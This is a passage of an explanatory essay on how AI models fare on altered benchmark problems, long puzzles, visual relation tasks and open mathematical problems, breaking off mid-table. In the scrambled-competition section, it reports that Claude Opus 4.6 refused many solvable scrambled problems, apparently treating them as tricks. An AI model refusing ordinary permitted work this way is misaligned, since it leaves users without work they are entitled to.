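The other was an impossible premise, where the right response is to object. Three of the models, including o4-mini, objected only 7 or 8 percent of the time. Otherwise, they mostly did the arithmetic and gave a number. The prompt had asked for a number, which may have encouraged this. But under the same prompt, the models refused more than 90 percent of questions that lacked essential information. They could detect when a calculation could not be completed, but rarely checked whether one that could be completed made sense.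 This failure comes closer to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had in mind than the drops in accuracy from new names and numbers do.

### Scrambled competition problems

School problems are now too easy to reveal much about the strongest models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) instead uses problems from the AIME competition and changes how the text looks without changing the mathematics. It applies 13 alterations that a simple program can undo. One reverses the word order, another swaps words for their opposites, and a third mixes two problems together letter by letter. The model had to restore the text and then solve the problem. The prompt included the rule where an alteration needed explaining.

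GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3 percent of its accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 percent. Open models lost far more, up to about 53 percent for the small Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 percent, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training led it to treat scrambled text as an attempt to trick it.

The results suggest that models often failed because they had trouble reading the altered problems. Several alterations break words into single letters, which disrupts their usual division into tokens. Gemini solved 99 percent of the 2024 problems when the text snaked back and forth across a grid in horizontal rows, but only 65 percent when the same text ran up and down in columns, even though the mathematics was identical. With the same change, Qwen3-30B, an open model, fell from 16 percent to almost nothing.

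Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning depends too heavily on how problems are usually presented. That seems right as a description of behaviour, although a model that can't recover the question never gets to the reasoning. The team kept every number the same so that arithmetic could not affect the comparison, so a model that restores the text has the original competition problem and can use any answer it remembers from training. GPT-5.4's small drop in performance is therefore strong evidence that it does not depend on familiar layout, but weaker evidence that it does not depend on familiar problems.

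### Riddles without the trick

Memory can also be a disadvantage when a tester alters a well-known problem so that the stock answer becomes wrong. In a traditional riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. In the version devised for *The Riddle Riddle*, he leaves on Monday, and the only explanation needed is that Monday is three days after Friday.

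The researchers collected 30 riddles, removed the trick from each by changing a few words, and gave both versions to nine models and 100 people.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Every model did worse on the altered riddles, though Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less affected than the others and answered 91 percent of all the questions correctly. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8 percent came from looking for a trick that was no longer there.

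To check whether memorisation was responsible, the researchers showed each model the first 40 percent of every genuine riddle and asked it to continue. Some models reproduced up to 43 percent of the riddles almost word for word. A model that had memorised a riddle was more likely to solve the genuine version and less likely to solve the altered one. This is better evidence of pattern matching than a drop in accuracy alone, because it links the errors to memorisation.

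The comparison with people is less fair than it looks in the table. None of the models used its reasoning mode, and each was prompted to give one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, while the human participants had pen, paper and unlimited time. The experiment therefore mainly shows how the models answer without a long chain of thought.

The researchers also excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, while the models had memorized many of them. Someone who had heard the cowboy riddle ten times might also blurt out "the horse is called Friday". The question "How is that possible?" suggests a puzzle even when the story contains none. The experiment leaves little doubt that familiar wording can mislead these models when they answer quickly, but it doesn't establish that they would fail if they reasoned before answering.

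### How people do on altered problems

Researchers who run tests like these often assume that the changes would not affect human reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that one would not expect a schoolchild with real mathematical understanding to vary as much as the models did when only names changed, but they did not test any children. People reason less consistently than this assumes. In earlier research mentioned by Studdiford and Lupyan, people who could state the rule for even numbers still sometimes judged 798 to be odd.

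Their own experiment used short everyday scenes in which a small change could alter the answer. In one, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the participant chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models did well on this version. When the soup was on the table instead, both often failed to choose "colder". In another scene, a painting is north of Ali, who then turns around. The painting is still to the north, but people found such questions harder than the same questions about a distant city, even though the answer is the same.

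The 142 people in the main group were right 71 percent of the time on average. A second group of 70 later saw some of the questions they had missed a second time. They tended to repeat their errors and even defended them, so carelessness was not the main cause. Gemma 4 12B, which matched people's errors best of the 46 models, averaged only 61 percent.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching for everyday causal reasoning. The evidence about mechanism comes only from the models, because researchers cannot switch off selected neurons in human participants. The scenes are also somewhat ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable interpretations, as with the irrelevant clauses.

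By contrast, the strongest models scored well above the human average (90 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 87 percent for GPT-5.2), and their answers resembled people's less closely. Sensitivity to wording therefore does not seem to be a fixed property of neural networks.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring what AI systems can do. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human means, and proposes borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. One warning is Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' unintentional cues.

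A horse named Clever Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof, and many observers were convinced that he could count. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions whose answers they did not know, and the horse failed. Hans had been getting correct answers by watching for small, unintentional movements that his questioners made when he reached the right number, rather than by counting.

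Testers who alter familiar problems use Pfungst's method of removing a possible cue and checking whether the answers are still right. For a language model, the cue could be the wording of a famous riddle or a set of numbers from a published test. Pfungst could look for the signal from where the questioner stood, but testers of language models usually have to guess which cues to remove.

Claude Opus 4.6's refusals on the scrambled competition problems don't show whether it could have solved them. Psychologists who study babies and animals also have to consider why a subject fails, since a baby may know where a toy is but be unable to reach for it.

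## Why do models fail as a puzzle gets longer?

Researchers can also make a problem harder by making it longer, so that the model has to apply the same rules more times. Language models that solve a small puzzle perfectly often fail on a larger version of it. Perhaps they never had a general method, or perhaps they had one and made a mistake while applying it.

### How small errors add up

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move ten disks, the player moves the top nine to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the target peg, then the nine back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. One disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and n disks take 2ⁿ − 1.

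Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the solution. Its chance of finishing is p multiplied by itself once for every move:

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically zero | 1.7% | 66% |
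| 15 | 32,767 | Practically zero | Practically zero | 4% |

A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of moving ten disks without an error, and about six chances in a quadrillion of moving fifteen. A symbolic program doesn't become less accurate as the puzzle gets longer, because it applies the rule at move 30,000 exactly as it did at move 1. A model that fails at fifteen disks is clearly less reliable than a symbolic program, but it may still have learned the same rule.

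### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, a team at Apple that included several of the researchers behind GSM-Symbolic published a study of such failures. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

- the Tower of Hanoi;
- checker jumping, in which red and blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour;
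- river crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too;
- blocks world, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

The team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini, among others. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and a program checked every move.

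The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but worse on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, all of them scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. They failed at checker jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves, and at river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11.

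The reasoning models also wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but the chains got shorter near the point of collapse, even though the models mostly had plenty of room to write more. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit, and suggested that current methods may be meeting fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was apparently less accurate on each move when the puzzle was larger, so compounding errors at a constant rate do not fully explain these results. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50. A model that made one mistake every 50 moves would fail nearly half of all five-disk puzzles, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost all of them.

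The team also put an algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt, but the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the models execute steps unreliably, since they had probably already seen the well-known algorithm in training. The result for checker jumping is harder to interpret because the algorithm in that prompt was a trial-and-error search. It tries every legal move and backs out of dead ends, so the models still had to do most of the work of finding a solution.

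### Output limits and impossible crossings

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which blamed the failures on the design of the experiments. The paper deserves some caution because Lawsen credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and a corrected version drops the original form of one main argument. Its three objections differ a lot in strength.

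The first explanation is that the models ran out of tokens. Lawsen originally assumed that a model must write out its whole list of moves repeatedly while reasoning, which would use up the token limit at about seven disks. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this. At roughly ten tokens per move, the 64,000 tokens Apple allowed are enough for 12 disks, and most models failed before nine. Lawsen now suggests that models stop before they reach the limit, and mentions one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". This could explain the shorter answers, but not the illegal moves that models made in the first tenth of a ten-disk solution.

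The second objection is correct. River crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, and Apple had counted the models' answers to these impossible puzzles as failures. The revised Apple study leaves these puzzles out. Its main finding for river crossing still holds, because the tested models were already failing at three pairs.

For the third objection, Lawsen asked four models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of moves. Accuracy was very high, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. A correct program has to contain the general rule, so these models could state the method. They may have remembered it, since the program is a standard textbook exercise. The test also doesn't show that the models can carry out the method themselves, because a computer running the program makes the 32,767 moves.

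Shojaee and colleagues answered that they wanted to measure reasoning, and compared their test to an exam in which students must integrate by hand even though software could do it. They also tested whether long answers fail because software picks each token partly at random, which gives every extra move another chance to go wrong. When they reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always used its most probable token, it solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18 percent with random picks. Unlucky picks were therefore not the main cause. The failures on river crossing and checker jumping support this, since 11 or 24 moves give few chances for an unlucky pick.

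*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, July 2025) tested both sides' claims with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study split the Tower of Hanoi into short stages. Each prompt gave the current position and asked for only the next few moves, so no answer came near the output limit. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks on. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

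The results for river crossing were very different. When the team used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, and the hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three. The larger puzzle is probably easier because it needs almost no planning. One pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time, so nobody is ever without their agent. Repeating the same two crossings gets all 100 pairs across in 197 crossings. No such routine works for five pairs with a boat for three, so the model has to search for one of very few solutions. Its failures there seem to come from trouble finding a method, since its success with 100 pairs shows that it can carry out a simple one for nearly 200 steps.

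### A million moves without a mistake

If models know how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but make mistakes carrying out the solution, catching those mistakes should let them solve much larger puzzles. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this on a 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model from OpenAI.

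Ordinary software called the model separately for every move. Each prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. The software repeated the prompt until the model had given one answer three more times than any other. It accepted that answer and put the new position into the next prompt.

If each vote is right with probability p, the required lead is k votes and the puzzle has s moves, the chance of finishing without a mistake is

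(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent of one another and, as the worst case, that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. With p = 0.999, it gives these results for 20 disks:

| Required lead | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real voting) | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

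Each vote added to the required lead makes a mistake about a thousand times less likely. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so very long puzzles remain feasible.

The system completed the puzzle without an error. Its mistakes on individual moves were not fully independent, which made voting less reliable. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about a tenth of the time, compared with roughly one time in a thousand for shorter answers, so the software discarded long or badly formatted answers before counting votes. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

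The experiment also helps explain Apple's results. When the model had to make only one move per call, its error rate hardly changed as the number of disks increased. Of the commercial models that Meyerson and colleagues compared, o3-mini made the fewest mistakes on single moves, although its accuracy had collapsed in Apple's tests. So the difficulty came from producing a long solution in one go while keeping track of a growing text of earlier moves, not from the individual moves getting harder.

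The model was given the strategy, although models often suggest the same one when asked. The software kept track of the position between calls and counted the votes. The result is strong evidence that a small neural network can apply a given rule correctly in a million different positions, but only with software that catches its errors.

### Mistakes that voting cannot fix

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gets a particular move right 40 percent of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60 percent. If a move needs a three-vote lead to be chosen, the right one wins only 23 percent of the time, and raising the required lead to ten votes lowers that to less than 2 percent.

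Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found moves like this in checker jumping. They gave several models a strategy that solves the puzzle and had them make one move at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini made few mistakes, and they were spread fairly evenly over the moves. In checker jumping, it made almost no mistakes on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. With voting, it solved 76 percent of puzzles with 11 checkers of each colour but only 16 percent with 12, which take just 168 moves.

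The model usually chose the right move on these hard steps but then wrote down the new position incorrectly. When a red checker joined a long row of red checkers, o4-mini tended to leave one out, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Transformers are known to have trouble copying long runs of identical symbols. In the Tower of Hanoi every disk has its own number, which may be why the same problem didn't arise there. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but did not test this.

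A mistake in the recorded position is permanent because each call receives only the latest position. If a checker has disappeared, the next prompt contains no sign that it was ever there. Splitting a task into single moves prevents errors caused by long text, but it also removes the information the model would need to detect a mistake.

The researchers therefore had the model predict eight moves at a time whenever its votes disagreed, and combined predictions starting from the current position with predictions starting one move earlier. This raised o4-mini's success rate on puzzles with 12 checkers of each colour from 16 to 56 percent, and it solved 76 percent of puzzles with 13. GPT-5.2 got the hardest move in one puzzle right only half the time when it started from that position, but every time when it started two moves earlier, so it clearly had the ability to make the move. These failures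 are thus failures of execution, specifically of copying and counting.

Most practical work offers more chances to recover from mistakes than a puzzle does. A programmer often discovers a mistake when a test fails, and a model that runs its own code can too. This is one reason models can make mistakes and still complete software tasks that take people many hours.

### Newer models and harder searches

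Newer models get further. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models without tools on nine puzzles, each at several levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80 percent of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70 percent. GPT-5 Pro almost always gave a complete answer, while weaker models often did not.

The results varied widely between puzzles. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained reliable throughout river crossing. In the Tower of Hanoi, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed level 4, but GPT-5 Pro failed it. Only GPT-5 Pro passed all six levels of Boolean satisfiability, which requires choosing "true" or "false" for each variable so that every condition in a list holds. An answer to this puzzle is a short list of values, so the difficulty is in finding it, not in writing out a long series of moves.

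Every model failed Sudoku at every level except GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, which passed at least the first. That level is supposed to check little more than whether a model understands the rules and the answer format, so the test itself may have been at fault. Utsho and colleagues also report results by level instead of by number of disks or checkers, so they are hard to compare with Apple's.

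They argue that real algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually as puzzles grow, while pattern matching would collapse abruptly, as most of the models did. But compounding errors also produce an abrupt collapse. At a constant 99.9 percent accuracy per move, success in the Tower of Hanoi falls from 77 percent with 8 disks to 1.7 percent with 12. So we can't tell from the shape of the curve whether a model lacks the right method or has it but makes occasional errors.

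Letting a symbolic program do the searching is a better way to separate failures to understand a problem from failures to solve it. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models translate planning problems into a formal language, and a symbolic planner then solved them. The problems came from PlanBench, which includes tasks such as delivering packages and stacking blocks, some with disguised vocabulary. Across the four kinds of problem tested, GPT-5.4 solved 7 to 49 percent by itself and 90 to 100 percent with the planner. It evidently understood the problems well enough to describe them formally, so most of its failures without the planner came from finding a valid plan or writing it out.

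Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and faster model than Gemini 3 Pro, solved 97 to 99 percent of the same kinds of problem without the planner, and adding the planner made almost no difference. GPT-5.4's weakness in that test is therefore not a limitation of neural networks in general.

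## Is seeing now harder for these models than reasoning?

Seeing includes noticing how the things in a picture relate to one another, and neural networks had trouble with this from the start. People who doubted that the networks could reason usually assumed that perception was their strength. The ImageNet results supported this assumption, but only for naming the main object in a photograph.

### Same or different

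Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, contrast two pictures. A deep convolutional network correctly labelled the first, a cluttered photograph, as containing a flute. The second shows only two black curves of identical shape, and after millions of training examples the same kind of network still could not tell such pictures from ones with two different curves.

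A network can recognise a flute by learning what flutes look like, but pairs of identical shapes have no common look, since the shapes could be circles or squiggles. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* explains that, to judge sameness, the network would have to describe each shape separately and then decide from how the descriptions relate. Ricci told Quanta Magazine (2021) that sameness was "the simplest thing you can ask about an image" without asking about its features. In symbolic terms, "same" is a rule with one variable in two places, much like the copying rule that Marcus's network failed to learn.

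Ricci and colleagues made images that each contained two small patterns of black and white squares, and gave every image two labels. The first recorded whether the patterns were arranged horizontally or vertically, and the second recorded whether they were identical. Because both tasks used the same images, any difference in difficulty had to come from the rule. The network learned the arrangement task immediately in every run and quickly approached 100 percent accuracy. On the identity task, more than half of the runs never rose above chance when the images were wider than 60 pixels, even with 20 million training images.

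Enlarging the patterns from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 squares made the task no harder, even though it raised the number of possible patterns from 512 to about 560 trillion, so the network was not memorising patterns. Enlarging the image did make the task harder. Ricci and colleagues suggest that the network learned templates that subtract one region of the image from another and check whether anything is left. Such a template works for any pattern, but only for one relative position of the two patterns, and an image 180 pixels wide allows over 40 times as many relative positions as one 30 pixels wide.

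Animals and people do much better than neural networks. Newborn ducklings have learned sameness from a single example. People needed about six examples to learn a harder rule, that one shape is the mirror image of the other, while the best network was close to chance after a million.

According to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, other researchers cited these results as evidence that networks of this type cannot learn the relation at all. That claim was too strong, because in 2019 networks that had first trained on ImageNet exceeded 95 percent on four problems of this kind, including the mirror-image one. They needed 400,000 training images, according to *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*. Another team needed only 20, but it first ran the images through a mathematical transform that makes repeated shapes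 easy to detect, so the network did only part of the comparison.

*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) then showed that a network could apply the relation to new kinds of images. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) showed that the older convolutional design could learn it through meta-learning, the approach Lake and Baroni had used for invented languages.

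Models that take both images and text now handle more abstract relations. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, showed models two pictures with the same made-up name. For example, each picture might show a row of shapes in the order small, large, small. The model then had to choose which of two new pictures the name also applied to: one with new shapes in the same order of sizes, or one with the old shapes in a different order. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose the matching order. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so about 43 percent of the time when it answered directly, and every time when it reasoned step by step.

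Neither choice is strictly wrong, so the test measures what a model attends to more than what it can do. GPT-5.4 chose a harder relation, based on equal numbers, 82.5 percent of the time. Minegishi and colleagues found that early layers of the open models group the pictures by object and late layers group them by relation. A direct answer depends on which grouping dominates.

### Counting circles and following lines

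*Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested models on drawings that a small child could describe. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) lists the tasks, which included counting the points where two lines cross, naming the circled letter in a word and following a coloured path on a subway map. Models could already count separate circles, so the researchers used five to nine overlapping ones, arranged like the Olympic rings. They concluded that the models failed to put visual details into words.

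Newer tests are harder for models but still easy for people. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 17 tasks, such as tracing a path through a maze and counting tangled loops. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while three human participants averaged 96.1 percent. In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), every model scored about 20 percent on an object-counting task with five possible answers, no better than guessing, while people scored 86.2 percent. However, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.6 percent on a sub-task about visible objects only.

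These results predate OpenAI's GPT-6 models and are weak evidence about the current leaders. But in November, *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reported consistent weaknesses across seven categories of visual task that people find easy.

### Humanity's First Exam

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026), which has 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 of them with an image. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants.

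Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. The best five were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single attempt. A stricter score gives the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On that score, the same five averaged 86 percent.

The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8 percent of single attempts. If its errors were random, it would answer a question correctly 16 times in a row only 70 percent of the time. It did so 92.4 percent of the time, because it kept missing the same few questions and almost always solved the rest. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always missed and half from questions it missed only sometimes.

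People also make mistakes on these tasks. Four people tried one question from each group, and Kelly and colleagues kept the group only if at least three of them succeeded. On the remaining questions, individuals were right 90.8 percent of the time, less often than the best models. But people and models had trouble with different kinds of task. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people were most accurate on images, at 84 percent, and least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, at 76 percent. Asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three out of four people left one out or added one. On the final questions, the models were on average most accurate on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, at 98 percent, and least accurate on images, at 83 percent.

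Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 percent of the models' wrong answers to visual perception. The two largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 percent of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 percent). Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, classified the errors. Gemini 4 Carbon classified them again, agreed in 84 percent of cases and attributed almost the same share to perception.

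The share of image questions, 58 percent, depends heavily on how the team chose the questions. A question qualified only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Each variant also had to be too hard for at least one model. Text questions that the models always solved were left out, so the high share of image questions may reflect what models were bad at in mid-2026.

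If all the visual errors came from image questions and all the others from text questions, each image question caused about twice as many errors as each text question. At those rates, only about a third of the errors would be visual on an exam where one question in five had an image. The 73 percent therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model's everyday mistakes are visual. The twofold difference is more informative, but it too applies only to questions that had already caused a failure.

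The selection may also have lowered people's scores on text questions, because a text question that a strong model gets wrong is probably fiddly, and people get fiddly questions wrong too. However, 16 of the 18 models came out after the team finished collecting questions, so the team did not choose questions to match those models' particular mistakes.

### From pixels to symbols

The grandparent program starts with facts already written as symbols. A model that receives the family tree as a drawing has to produce those facts itself, by working out which line connects which names. If two lines cross, the model might follow the wrong one and read that Bob is Erik's parent, when Bob's child is really Charlie. It would then deduce that Alice is Erik's grandparent, which is false even though the deduction is valid.

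If a model misreads a drawing, rechecking the deduction won't reveal the mistake. The model would have to look at the drawing again and read it differently. Misreadings also add up, as wrong moves do in the Tower of Hanoi. A model can do a great deal when its symbols are accurate. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra turned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 into compact logical rules.

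However, a model can read a picture correctly and still answer a question about it wrongly. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), models had to transcribe a diagram before solving a counting problem about it. The main model made 144 errors, and in 115 of them its transcription was exact, so the calculation must have gone wrong. It also failed the other 29 problems when it received them as text. The problems used labelled diagrams, which are probably easier to transcribe than a photograph of keys bunched on a ring.

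*Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about counting shapes. The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.7 single shapes cut out of a scene and found that most of its counting errors did not come from missing or misreading individual shapes. Counting also requires keeping track of what one has already counted, which people often do with a finger. Some of the miscounts that Kelly and colleagues classify as perceptual may instead be failures to keep track, which is closer to following a procedure than to seeing.

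### A robot with a language model in control

A robot has to turn camera images into a plan and the plan into movements. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put language models in control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. A harness let the models write and run code. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout.

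GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

The test is better evidence about the models' physical skill as a whole than about their sight, because the success rates don't separate failures of vision from failures of movement. Some of the tasks do fit the view that the models can reason but can't see, since the abacus and the piano reward working out an answer first, and a shirt has no fixed shape to reason about. But fitting the part onto the cart takes precise movement as well as precise vision, and a model that sees a plate well may still drop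 it.

### Has the gap reversed?

Kelly and colleagues ran the same models with different amounts of reasoning before the answer. The table gives the stricter score, in percent, for four of them:

| Model | Mathematical and algorithmic tasks, low effort | The same, highest effort | Image tasks, low effort | The same, highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2 | 98.3 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
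| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57.2 | 96.0 | 84.3 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1 | 97.5 | 66.8 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 62.4 |

With little reasoning, the first three still fit the old description of neural networks, because they do better with images than with rules. With more reasoning, they do better with rules. At low effort, five of the 18 models scored higher on images than on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, and at the highest effort none did. Averaged over all 18, extra reasoning added 28.5 points on questions that set strict conditions for the answer and 1.9 points on counting objects. The team's choice of questions affects how hard each category is, but it can't easily explain the difference between these gains, because each was measured by testing the same models on the same questions.

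A chain of thought helps a model with a long deduction but gives it no new information about the image. A model that misjudges which way an arrow points can reason at length from that mistake.

So the gap has reversed for models that reason at length, but only some visual tasks are now hard for them. They recognise objects well, and their typical errors are in counting objects, locating one relative to another and tracing lines. These tasks, like the same-different task, depend on relations between the parts of an image, so the weakness resembles one that vision networks already had in 2018. It is also shrinking. At its highest effort, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about as well on images (90.2 percent) as on questions about reasoning and language (88.9 percent), although the second figure is based on only 18 groups of questions.

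## Have neural networks solved problems that were open?

A language model may answer a riddle or an exam question correctly from memory. This is much less likely with an open problem, because there is no known solution to memorise. The model might still find the answer in an obscure paper, or guess it if the problem only needs a yes or no. The best evidence therefore comes from famous problems that specialists have tried to solve for decades and whose solutions are too intricate to guess.

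Language models solved many open problems in 2026, including three simple enough to explain here, one each in geometry, algebra and the theory of computation.

### Points at distance one

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) gives two simple arrangements. A row of points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing has about 2n, because each point has four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

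A grid has more pairs at distance 1 if we choose its spacing well. On a grid with spacing 1, twelve points lie at distance 5 from a point far from the edge: four along its row and column, and eight that are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other. If we shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, these distances become 1, so each such point has 12 partners instead of 4. Starting from distance 65 gives 36 partners. But longer distances need larger grids, so the number of partners grows very slowly with n. Erdős's best arrangement has about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C, and the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. He conjectured that the exponent must approach 1 in every arrangement.

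In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture by showing that there are arbitrarily large arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. At that value, the guaranteed number of partners per point doubles only when the number of points grows about 3 × 10²¹ times. The improvement is too small to see in any arrangement drawn on paper, but it is enough to disprove the conjecture, which required the exponent to approach 1 as n grows.

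Grid points can be treated as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Like ordinary whole numbers, they factor into primes, and a distance built from more of the right primes gives each point more partners at that distance. Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes. The model instead kept the primes fixed and used an endless series of ever more complicated number systems, as Arul Shankar explains in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, a companion paper by nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom. The points in these systems have many dimensions, and the proof flattens them onto the plane while preserving the distances of 1. A 1964 theorem by Golod and Shafarevich guarantees that suitable number systems exist.

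OpenAI had not built the model specifically for mathematics, and gave it the problem as part of a test on a collection of Erdős's questions. The model produced the proof in one go, and people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the write-up. The nine mathematicians checked and simplified the argument. Sawin, for example, noticed that one prime was enough where the model had used many.

Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, thinks people missed the counterexample because finding it took an unlikely combination: a good mathematician who seriously tried to disprove something Erdős believed, thought other number systems were worth the time, and knew the relevant number theory. Sawin points out that the natural method gives Erdős's old result again with any single number system, so nothing suggests that a series of them would do better. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had looked for a counterexample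 using number systems of limited complexity and found none.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture had been open for almost 90 years. It is about maps that move every point in space to a new position, using formulas built only from addition and multiplication. The conjecture is that if such a map always sends nearby points to different places, it also sends distant points to different places.

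The conjecture is about maps made from polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo the original. A map can't be undone if it sends two points to the same place, and this can happen even when it keeps nearby points apart. For example, if every car on a spiral ramp in a car park dropped straight down to the ground, cars parked side by side would land side by side, but a car one storey up would land on top of the car below.

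In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found a map in three dimensions for which this is false. The mathematician Terence Tao gives the formulas in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With u = 1 + xy, the point (x, y, z) goes to:

| New coordinate | Formula |
|---|---|
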